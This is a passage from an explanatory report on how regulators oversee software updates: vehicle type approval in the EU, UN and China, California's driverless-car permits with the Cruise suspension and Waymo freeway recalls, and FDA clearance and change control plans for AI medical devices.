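The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Losing this certificate has more serious consequences than losing the one under Regulation 156, because the authority treats its expiry or withdrawal as a modification of the vehicle's approval and may withdraw the approval as well.

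After launch, the manufacturer must immediately report any collision while the system is engaged that causes an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold. It has a month to report certain other problems that need a remedy. Once a year, it must show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before launch. The vehicle must also log the software version at each recorded event, which would let an investigator connect a series of near-misses with a particular update.

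These reports partly make up for the manufacturer's freedom to classify its own updates. The authority would hear quickly about a crash caused by the retrained motorcycle detector. If the detector only made the vehicle brake a little late, it could be up to a year before the authority reviewed the update, and it might not notice the problem even then.

The regulation is stricter about hardware than software. The manufacturer must notify the authority of any change to the components of the sensing system, and the authority assesses the change further. The software identification has to change only if the new version alters a unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". The manufacturer must therefore notify the authority when it replaces a camera, but may not have to when it rewrites the software that interprets the camera's pictures, even though the rewrite could affect the driving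 more.

The EU has also limited the risk by capping the number of vehicles. It has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022 under a scheme for small production runs, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the cap in March 2026, starting with automated valet parking, where cars move very slowly. In exchange, it added technical requirements and test scenarios for parking.

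### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, notes that the rules rely on a safety case rather than a single performance measure. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, evidence from simulation, track and road, and continuous monitoring after launch. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

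The forum adopted the same requirements in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, so countries that apply it must accept one another's approvals. A parallel global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. These countries write the requirements into their own law and do not have to recognise one another's approvals. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that members may use either type approval, where an authority decides whether a vehicle complies, or self-certification, where the manufacturer declares that it does.

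UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but François Guichard, secretary of the working party that developed them, told AFP in a report carried by CTV News that he expected January 2027. January is more plausible for Regulation 185, because the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object to a new regulation. On that timetable, no authority could yet grant an approval under it in early December 2026.

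### China's catalogue, update filings and conditional permits

China combines a published catalogue with individual conditions. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which firms may build cars and which models they may sell, and publishes the results in numbered batches. Batch 411 contained 1,019 new products from 459 firms, according to Gasgoo's *MIIT's 411th New Vehicle Filing* (2026). Permission comes from the ministry's decision on each application, so the catalogue is closer to a register of decisions than to an approved list. The difference matters little to buyers, who generally can't register a new Chinese-built car unless it is in the catalogue.

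China also requires carmakers to tell the authorities about updates that European firms could release without notice. An April 2022 notice from a centre that works for the ministry requires carmakers to file each over-the-air update before releasing it. If the update does not affect safety, emissions, energy use or theft protection, the carmaker can release it after filing. If it affects any of these, the carmaker must submit evidence that the car still complies, and must amend the catalogue entry before release if a listed technical parameter changes. Updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above need the ministry's approval. At Level 3, the car drives itself in set conditions, but a person must take over when the system signals.

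Under these rules, the manufacturer would have to submit a filing to the ministry even for the hypothetical music player update. The retrained motorcycle detector would need approval because it is part of a Level 3 system, whether or not the manufacturer considered the change important. But in an ordinary driver-assistance system, how the same change is treated would again depend on the manufacturer's judgement, because the manufacturer prepares the filing and assesses whether the change affects safety.

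The ministry granted the first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025. One went to a Changan model for use in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on named expressways in Chongqing. The other went to a model from BAIC's Arcfox brand for use at up to 80 km/h on named roads in Beijing. Designated companies were to run the cars in a pilot scheme, so private buyers could not simply switch the feature on. The approvals thus limited speed, place and operator, which an ordinary catalogue entry does not. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reported that work on a second batch was under way in October 2026.

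At first the ministry had no mandatory national standard for judging such systems. It announced one for Levels 3 and 4 in August 2026, and TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported that the full text, GB 44721-2026, had been released by 1 September. A common standard should make applications easier to compare, but a decision is still needed on where a particular model may drive itself.

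Firms seeking to exceed the first permits' limits can collect evidence under separate testing permits. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported in December that the carmaker BYD had several vehicles on the road under such a permit. It lets BYD test its system at 120 km/h, which is 40 km/h above the higher of the two 2025 speed limits, but not sell cars with that feature.

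## California's permits for driverless cars

The United States has no type approval, and carmakers certify their own vehicles under federal law. States decide who may drive on their roads, and California uses this power to require permits for driverless cars. A company that wants to charge passengers needs permission from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether the company may carry passengers in them.

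These permits are individual authorisations, and the DMV's online list of the companies that hold them is only a register.

### Testing and deployment permits

California's current rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, set out three stages, which the DMV describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company first tests with a safety driver in the vehicle, then tests without one, and then applies to deploy, which means operating outside a testing programme. Cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and heavy trucks 500,000. At all three stages, the company must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. During testing, it reports mileage, collisions, hard braking, system failures and cases where a vehicle became stuck, and these records become evidence for its deployment application.

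The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the deployment rules, also requires a description of the safety case. It must cover hardware and software faults, the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The company must submit a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and show that it has told local authorities where and when the cars will run. Whoever completes a plan or report must sign it under penalty of perjury. The fee is $3,275.

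The company proposes most of the permit's limits. It describes the operational design domain, including roads, area, weather and hours, and certifies that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The DMV approves the application if it is complete and the department is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The permit has no expiry date.

These limits can be very loose. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes what the DMV has approved for Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The approval covers all types of road, all speed limits, all hours, and rain and fog of any density. Waymo may not run cars without a driver when snow or ice is widespread on the road, but this is rare in most Californian cities, so the main limit is the area shown on the map. Waymo may tighten or relax its own operating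 limits from day to day, as long as it stays within the approved domain.

Companies have other duties whatever the domain. Since July 2026, they have had to certify that emergency services can reach remote staff within 30 seconds, and they must direct their cars to leave an area within two minutes of an emergency official's message. Police can also issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the company then has 72 hours to respond, and that the DMV can demand information about risky behaviour or unpermitted driving.

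### Permission to carry passengers

The CPUC has separate programmes for free pilot rides and paid services, and its requirements for paid services depend on whether a safety driver is in the car. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets out the requirements for paid rides without a safety driver. A company needs a DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan must explain, for instance, how a blind passenger will find the right car, how riders can reach the company during a trip, and what staff will do if someone outside the car threatens riders. If the company offers shared rides, the plan must also cover harassment and assault.

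The CPUC leaves driving safety to the DMV. Its conditions concern passengers, so it does not add to the DMV's speed or weather limits. A company must submit a revised safety plan for approval before making a change that would "materially affect the approaches" in the plan. An update to the driving software would meet this test only if it affected how the company protects passengers.

Anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on certain grounds. In early 2026, San Diego's public transport agency objected to Waymo's plan to expand there. It feared that stalled cars would block buses and trams, which it said had happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted local governments to have a say. CPUC staff rejected the protest because road safety was a matter for the DMV and the Commission had already settled the question of local control, but they asked Waymo for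 more detail on how it would protect riders during major disruptions and prevent children from riding alone.

### Waymo's expansion

Waymo's driverless testing in California goes back to 2018, when, as Billington (2018) reported in *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*, it received a testing permit. The CPUC's letter gives the later steps towards paid driverless service:

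| DMV approval | What it covered or added | Waymo's request to the CPUC | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2022 | San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| 11 January 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| 17 March 2025 | More of the Peninsula and San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
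| 21 November 2025 | More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

The first approval needed a Commission decision, but staff could approve the later ones because this only required checking the revised plans against existing rules. The fourth still took almost nine months from the DMV's decision, partly because Waymo waited more than two months before applying to the CPUC. When the DMV approved the expansion, Waymo was already providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, and it hoped to carry its first San Diego passengers in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

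The table omits one of Waymo's riskier steps, which was to begin offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. The domain that the DMV had approved in March 2025 already included freeways, so Waymo probably needed no amendment. The permit system gave the agencies several chances to examine a new neighbourhood, but it did not require a new decision when the cars began carrying the public at much higher speeds.

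### Which changes need approval

Under the 2026 rules, a company must apply to amend its deployment permit, and wait for approval, before it:

- changes the level of automation
- uses a new type of road or a new area
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- removes a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- adds a make or model of vehicle
- changes the permitted days or hours

For most cars, an amendment requires at least 25,000 miles of testing and an updated safety case. Changes to the company's name, contact details or remote staff require only written notice within ten business days.

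An ordinary software release triggers neither procedure. A company does not have to tell the DMV in advance about an update that changes how its cars react to cyclists on the same streets, however large the change. A release needs approval if it makes one of the listed changes possible, for instance by letting cars drive in fog that the permit excludes. The DMV can also immediately suspend a permit if a company deploys self-driving functions that it left out of its application, but a disclosed function does not count as new because it performs better or worse than before.

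Each applicant certifies that it will update its software whenever safety requires it and in time for any change in traffic law. Privately owned cars may not drive themselves until they have installed these updates. However, the DMV receives a new safety case mainly when a company expands, so a company that stayed within its original area could replace its driving software many times without submitting one. For such releases, the review lag has no upper limit unless a crash, a complaint or a request for information brings the change to the DMV's attention.

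### The Cruise suspension

The DMV therefore depends heavily on what companies tell it after launch. A collision in San Francisco tested this arrangement on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

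Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them video from the car. According to the DMV, the footage ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. The department learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but that connection problems had interfered. Staff had not told the officials about the dragging. The firm did not find that staff had intended to deceive anyone.

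On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The CPUC suspended Cruise's permission for paid driverless rides on the same day. Within two days Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and in November it recalled 950 of them to change how they behaved after a crash. Its chief executive resigned that month.

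Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the CPUC's case and $1.5 million to the federal regulator over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. General Motors cited the cost of building the business and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only reason for its decision.

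The permit let the DMV stop the cars but gave it no independent way to check what they had done. The DMV learned only from another agency that its information was incomplete. The recorder that the 2026 rules require might not have helped either, because it must store sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging happened afterwards. The DMV can now suspend a permit if a company does not answer a request for information, but officials still need a reason to make the request.

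Yet the power to suspend also gives companies a strong reason to be candid. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines, which totalled little more than $2 million. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and can suspend one after 30 days' notice for other misleading submissions. The threat works best when a company expects someone else to discover the truth. In Cruise's case there was a victim, a crash scene and a federal inquiry. A company that concealed a run of near-misses on empty roads would be much less likely to be caught.

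### Federal self-certification and a Waymo recall

The California Code of Regulations (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00*) explains that under federal law, nobody may sell a vehicle for public roads unless the maker itself certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards or has an exemption. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards. A maker that later finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and correct it through a recall, which may be only a software update.

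In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. It was Waymo's second recall in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the earlier recall concerned flooded lanes on faster roads.

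NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed in Phoenix, Arizona. An internal safety committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its handling of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either not recognised the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

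Waymo decided on 8 June to conduct a recall, and NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2026) dates the company's report to 12 June. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo owned all the cars and finished the updates in two weeks, whereas a recall of ordinary cars can take many months because owners have to visit a garage.

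The state permit seems to have played little or no part in finding the fault. Waymo's staff identified it from incidents on the road, and six of the 13 cars named in the report were in Arizona, where California's permit does not apply. The DMV's examination before launch had not prevented the problem either, since the cars had already been carrying the public on freeways for about five months. Self Driving Cars 360 reported in *Waymo restricts freeway rides after robotaxis enter work zones* that Waymo said it had notified state and federal regulators, which suggests that the company informed the DMV rather than the other way round.

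The permit may still have had an indirect effect by giving Waymo more reason to investigate quickly. But the rules also give companies a reason not to report defects, because the DMV can immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open recall. The rules partly offset this by requiring companies to send the DMV a copy of any federal defect report on the day they file it.

### The freeway restriction of November 2026

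The problem returned on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A DMV spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that repeated entries into construction zones, despite earlier restrictions and corrective action after the May incidents, made Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

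From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order covered both the deployment and driverless testing permits. City services continued, and Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

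The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto (2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) lists these cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles County as the only places where Waymo had allowed freeway driving. Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that it was using the pause to evaluate its performance.

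Installing the recall software on every car did not keep the cars out of construction zones, and it is unclear whether they failed in November for the same reason as in May. Federal law did not require Waymo to get NHTSA's approval before returning to the freeways in June. This time, Waymo must satisfy the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV has not set a date for its decision.

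## Medical software: individual clearance and pre-agreed change plans

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a stricter rule on updates than California has for driverless cars. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA decision before making any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, even if the device keeps the same name and does the same job. For software that learns from data, this could mean a new application each time the developers retrain it. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that lets the FDA approve planned changes at the same time as the device.

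### Three routes to market

Software is generally a medical device under American law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The AI-enabled devices on the FDA's published list reached the market by one of three routes, and each route ends in a decision on one manufacturer's device.

The most common route is the 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer picks a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and shows that its own device is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness. For software that reads scans, the evidence is often a test on stored images with known diagnoses. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial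 Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that clearance does not require prospective testing on people.

The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that carry low to moderate risk and have no predicate. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective under certain controls. General controls, such as labelling rules, apply to all devices, and the FDA can add special controls for the new type, such as a particular performance test or label warning. Later manufacturers can use the first device as their predicate and apply through the 510(k) route, but they must meet the same special controls. The special controls therefore work like the conditions of a general permit, although each later device still needs its own clearance.

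Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer must give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from its own evidence, typically including clinical studies, and cannot rely on a comparison with an existing device. The FDA must refuse approval if the manufacturing methods break its quality rules, but under the 510(k) route it can withhold clearance on that ground only if the failure is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. After approval, the manufacturer must also meet continuing conditions, such as filing periodic reports.

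Almost all AI-enabled devices use the 510(k) route. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of the 903 devices the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 had 510(k) clearance and 22 came through De Novo, which leaves four for premarket approval. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by a consultancy for life-science companies, notes that the FDA usually decides a 510(k) within 90 days and aims to decide a De Novo request within 150. Both targets count only FDA review days. For AI-enabled devices cleared in 2025, the median time from submission to clearance was 142 days.

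### The list of AI-enabled devices

The FDA's list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts 1,230 of them in radiology and 154 in cardiology. It counts 335 decisions in 2025, up from 235 in 2024. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, had earlier counted 331 for 2025. Such totals vary because the FDA keeps adding older decisions to the list.

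The list is a register, so an entry gives no permission. FDA staff add a device after its clearance or approval if they recognise it as AI-enabled. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that carries the list, they identify these devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summary of the decision or in the device's classification. A manufacturer whose summary never mentions machine learning can therefore legally sell a device that is not on the list. By contrast, an entry in Germany's directory of health apps lets patients claim the cost from public insurers.

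The list can also lag well behind the FDA's decisions. Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, noted that the agency did not update it between September 2024 and July 2025, although anyone could look up new decisions in its searchable databases. The September 2026 update covered only decisions made by 29 June.

Each entry links to a database record and, where there is one, a public summary of the evidence. The FDA warns that these summaries leave out most of the information a manufacturer may have submitted. The list is also a poor guide to what software a hospital is running today, because it records decisions, and an entry keeps its old date if the manufacturer changes the software without needing a new decision.

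### When a software change needs a new submission

The manufacturer of a device with 510(k) clearance ordinarily needs a new clearance if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in the intended use. The quoted wording covers improvements as well as risks, so a manufacturer that retrains a model to find many more tumours may need clearance for the better version. The test is wider for devices with premarket approval. Any change that affects their safety or effectiveness normally requires a supplement to the approval, even if the effect is not significant.

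The manufacturer applies these tests itself, much as a carmaker does under UN Regulation 156. If it decides a change is below the threshold, it records the change in its own files and releases it. For devices with premarket approval, it also includes such changes in its periodic reports. The FDA may therefore not be told about a minor change to a 510(k) device, and the agency depends on the manufacturer to recognise a major one.

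The ordinary test is poorly suited to software that developers expect to retrain often. The median clearance time in 2025 was 142 days, so a company that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last. The company could combine several improvements in one submission, but doctors would work with an older and perhaps less accurate version in the meantime.

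### The statute and the change plan

The December 2022 law added section 515C to the Act. Under this section, a manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already cleared or approved. This is the leading example of a pre-agreed change plan. The FDA can also require suitable labelling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Section 515C does not mention De Novo requests, but the FDA accepts plans in these requests under its existing powers and expects to include requirements for the plans in the special controls.

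The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the details, and the version reissued in August 2025 keeps the same three parts to a plan. Manufacturers may depart from the guidance if they meet the law in another way, but they must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. If the manufacturer and the FDA cannot agree on a plan during review, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorise the device without it.

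In the change plan, the manufacturer lists each modification it intends to make and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan might cover retraining to improve accuracy, compatibility with more scanner models, or better performance for a patient group already in the device's approved population. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether software will make the changes automatically.

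A plan can allow different changes in different places, so that a hospital's copy of a device adapts to its own patients. Two hospitals could then have different versions of the device under the same clearance. Vehicle type approval depends on every unit matching the approved design, whereas a change plan has to describe the local conditions that justify a difference.

**The modification protocol.** This is the method for making and checking each change, and it has four components:

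- Data: which patients and hospitals the new data will come from, how experts will establish the correct answer for each case, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people training the model.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a decline in performance.
- Tests: the measures, statistical methods and pass marks, all fixed in advance. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version.
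- Release: how the manufacturer will install the update, tell users about it and watch for problems afterwards.

A manufacturer that cannot resolve a version's test failure must record the result and keep that version off the market. It may repeat the tests only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), in its summary of the August 2025 guidance, lists the monitoring details the FDA looks for, including how often the manufacturer will check real-world performance and how it would return users to an earlier version. A new version needs a new device identifier if the device must carry one, whereas a vehicle's software identifier changes only when an update affects an approval.

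In the impact assessment, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how the tests would control those risks. It also has to consider how the changes affect each other and what happens if it makes them all. Two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together, for example if a retrained model works well on the old scanners but less well on newly added ones.

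### An update inside a plan and one outside it

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The FDA gives no figures for it, so the numbers here are invented.

The manufacturer keeps a locked test set of 1,500 X-rays, which its developers never train on and cannot see while they work on the model. A tube is misplaced in 500 of them. The cleared version finds 460 of the 500, a sensitivity of 92%, and raises a false alarm on 100 of the other 1,000.

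The plan allows retraining on new X-rays of the same kind if the retrained version meets two requirements. To guard against lucky results, the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie above 88%. False alarms must not exceed 120 in 1,000. The table shows the results for the cleared version and three candidates, with intervals calculated by Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

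| Version | Misplaced tubes found, of 500 | Lower end of the 95% interval | False alarms, of 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared version | 460 (92%) | 89.3% | 100 | Already on sale |
| A: retrained on new X-rays | 465 (93%) | 90.4% | 90 | Manufacturer may release it |
| B: retrained on other new X-rays | 450 (90%) | 87.1% | 60 | Fails the sensitivity test |
| C: version A plus detection of collapsed lungs | 465 (93%) | 90.4% | 90 | Needs a new submission |

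Version A falls within the plan, so the manufacturer updates the label, tells hospitals what has changed, files the test results and releases the software without applying to the FDA. Version B's measured sensitivity is above the floor, but with only 500 positive cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be below 88%. The manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, even though it raises far fewer false alarms.

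Version C is outside the plan, however well it performs. The FDA gives an almost identical example in which the new function is assumed to be as accurate as the old one. The manufacturer still needs a new submission, because the plan didn't cover collapsed lungs and nobody at the agency has considered how missing one would affect a patient.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't follow the agreed protocol. For example, the protocol might require three radiologists to agree on whether each tube is misplaced, but the manufacturer can find only one. Even if version A still scored 93%, the manufacturer would probably need a new submission, because it didn't measure the score the way the FDA had agreed to.

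The locked test set also has weaknesses. A model whose true sensitivity was exactly 88% would have about a 2% chance of passing the sensitivity test. If developers tried 20 such models and the results were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one passed. The real figure would be lower because results on the same images are not fully independent, but repeated use can still make a pass less reliable. The FDA therefore suggests that manufacturers explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about the test data. A test set can also become outdated as hospitals buy new machines and treat different patients. Replacing the images keeps the test relevant but makes it harder to compare a new version's score with the original's.

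### What the FDA learns after release

Under a change plan, the FDA judges the method for producing new versions and may never judge a particular version. The manufacturer keeps the evidence for each update in its own files. If it later applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise its earlier updates so that the FDA can understand how the device now performs. However, the agency does not intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate.

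The review lag is therefore hard to state. The kind of change is assessed before release, so there is no lag, but the actual software may never be assessed. This still constrains the manufacturer more than Regulation 156, which largely leaves it to decide whether an update matters. The plan contains pass marks that the manufacturer cannot adjust afterwards, and an inspector visiting the company can check its records against them.

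Most manufacturers do not yet use these plans. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of 295 AI-enabled devices cleared in 2025, or 10.2%, had one. The share for the whole list is probably lower, since about two-thirds of the listed decisions were made before 2025, when the guidance was new. Some manufacturers may see little reason to prepare a plan for software they rarely retrain. Others may find it hard to predict their changes in enough detail, because a plan helps only with improvements the company can describe in advance.

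Prediction will be harder still for devices built on generative AI, which can produce text and perform many tasks. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. By November it had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A minimum sensitivity makes sense for a program that answers one yes-or-no question about an X-ray, but it is much less clear what standard to set for a program that writes the whole radiology report. An international forum of device regulators has also issued new guidance intended to bring national rules on change plans for software closer together, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

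### Clinical evidence behind the clearances

A fixed pass mark protects patients only if the original evidence was sound, but several researchers have found little published clinical evidence for AI-enabled devices. IntuitionLabs describes a review of 691 cleared devices in which only 1.6% cited data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched the FDA's records, a trial registry and the medical literature. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, 12 had posted results and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had been tested on patient outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

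Manufacturers may have tested their software more than these figures suggest, because public summaries omit much of what the FDA receives, and a company that tests its software on stored scans need not register a trial. It would also be demanding to require a study of death rates for a program that only reorders a radiologist's queue. But a test on stored scans cannot show whether doctors respond sensibly to the program's alerts, or whether the program works as well in a hospital with different equipment. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review which found that even AI programs with strong evidence before launch frequently perform worse in varied clinical settings. A retrained version that beats its predecessor on stored scans could have the same problem.

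### Early recalls

Lee and colleagues examined whether devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. In November 2024 they matched the 950 devices then on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database. They used the public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial.

Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. Of these, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 concerned delayed or lost functions. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) occurred within 12 months of clearance, which the researchers put at roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. An estimated 96.6% of devices went through their first year without a recall.

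After adjustment for medical specialty, period of clearance and type of company, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies have more units in use, so someone is more likely to notice a fault.

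The study has important limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They could see only publicly reported validation, so some devices in the "none" group may have had unpublished tests. They also missed faults that manufacturers fixed through software updates without calling them recalls. The study probably overstates the share of recalls that happened early, because devices cleared after 2022 had not been on sale long enough to have later ones.

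The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault in six related products could count six times. Not every recall was about AI. The list includes scanners and other machines that contain some AI, and 14 of the recall events involved physical hazards. A spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

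Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. Trials are rare among AI-enabled devices of every kind, so the comparison between devices with and without validation is better evidence. That comparison shows an association but cannot prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective testing, or issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. A 510(k) clearance currently has no end date. An expiry date would require the FDA to review the version then in use, after doctors had used the device for a while. It would also add to the agency's workload and might take useful devices away from hospitals while manufacturers collected the data.

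### Whether small changes accumulate

Critics of the 510(k) route worry about chains of comparison. A new device has to match one earlier device, called a predicate, which may itself have been cleared because it matched an older one. Suppose reviewers accepted a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity each time because it seemed unimportant. After five generations, a sensitivity of 92% would have fallen to 82%. The FDA has no such standard allowance, but comparing each device only with the previous one would not reveal the total decline. Lunde also lists reliance on predicates among the reasons manufacturers do so little rigorous testing.

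Change plans could make this worse by adding a series of unreviewed steps between one clearance and the next. Congress addressed that risk in section 515C, which requires a manufacturer that uses a device with a plan as its predicate to compare its own device with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. A competitor of the feeding-tube program would therefore have to match the original version, not a weaker later one. The plan itself can also stop a gradual decline, because the 88% floor stays the same for every update and the recommended comparison with the original device would reveal losses too small to notice from one version to the next.

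This answers the objection for changes made under one plan, but only partly for the 510(k) route as a whole. If the manufacturer later obtains a new clearance for a device that includes its earlier updates, that device can become a predicate. The FDA will have examined its current performance, but the next device can then be compared with the updated version instead of the original. Special controls could limit this drift if the FDA wrote a minimum level of performance into them, because every later device of that type would have to meet it.

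## Medical software: directories of approved products

FDA clearance, like its European equivalents, lets a manufacturer sell a device but doesn't require anyone to buy it. Insurers and hospitals must still choose among the legal products, and some health systems publish lists for this purpose. Germany has a directory of health apps that public insurers must pay for. The National Health Service (NHS) in England has a registry of suppliers whose AI tools write up medical consultations.

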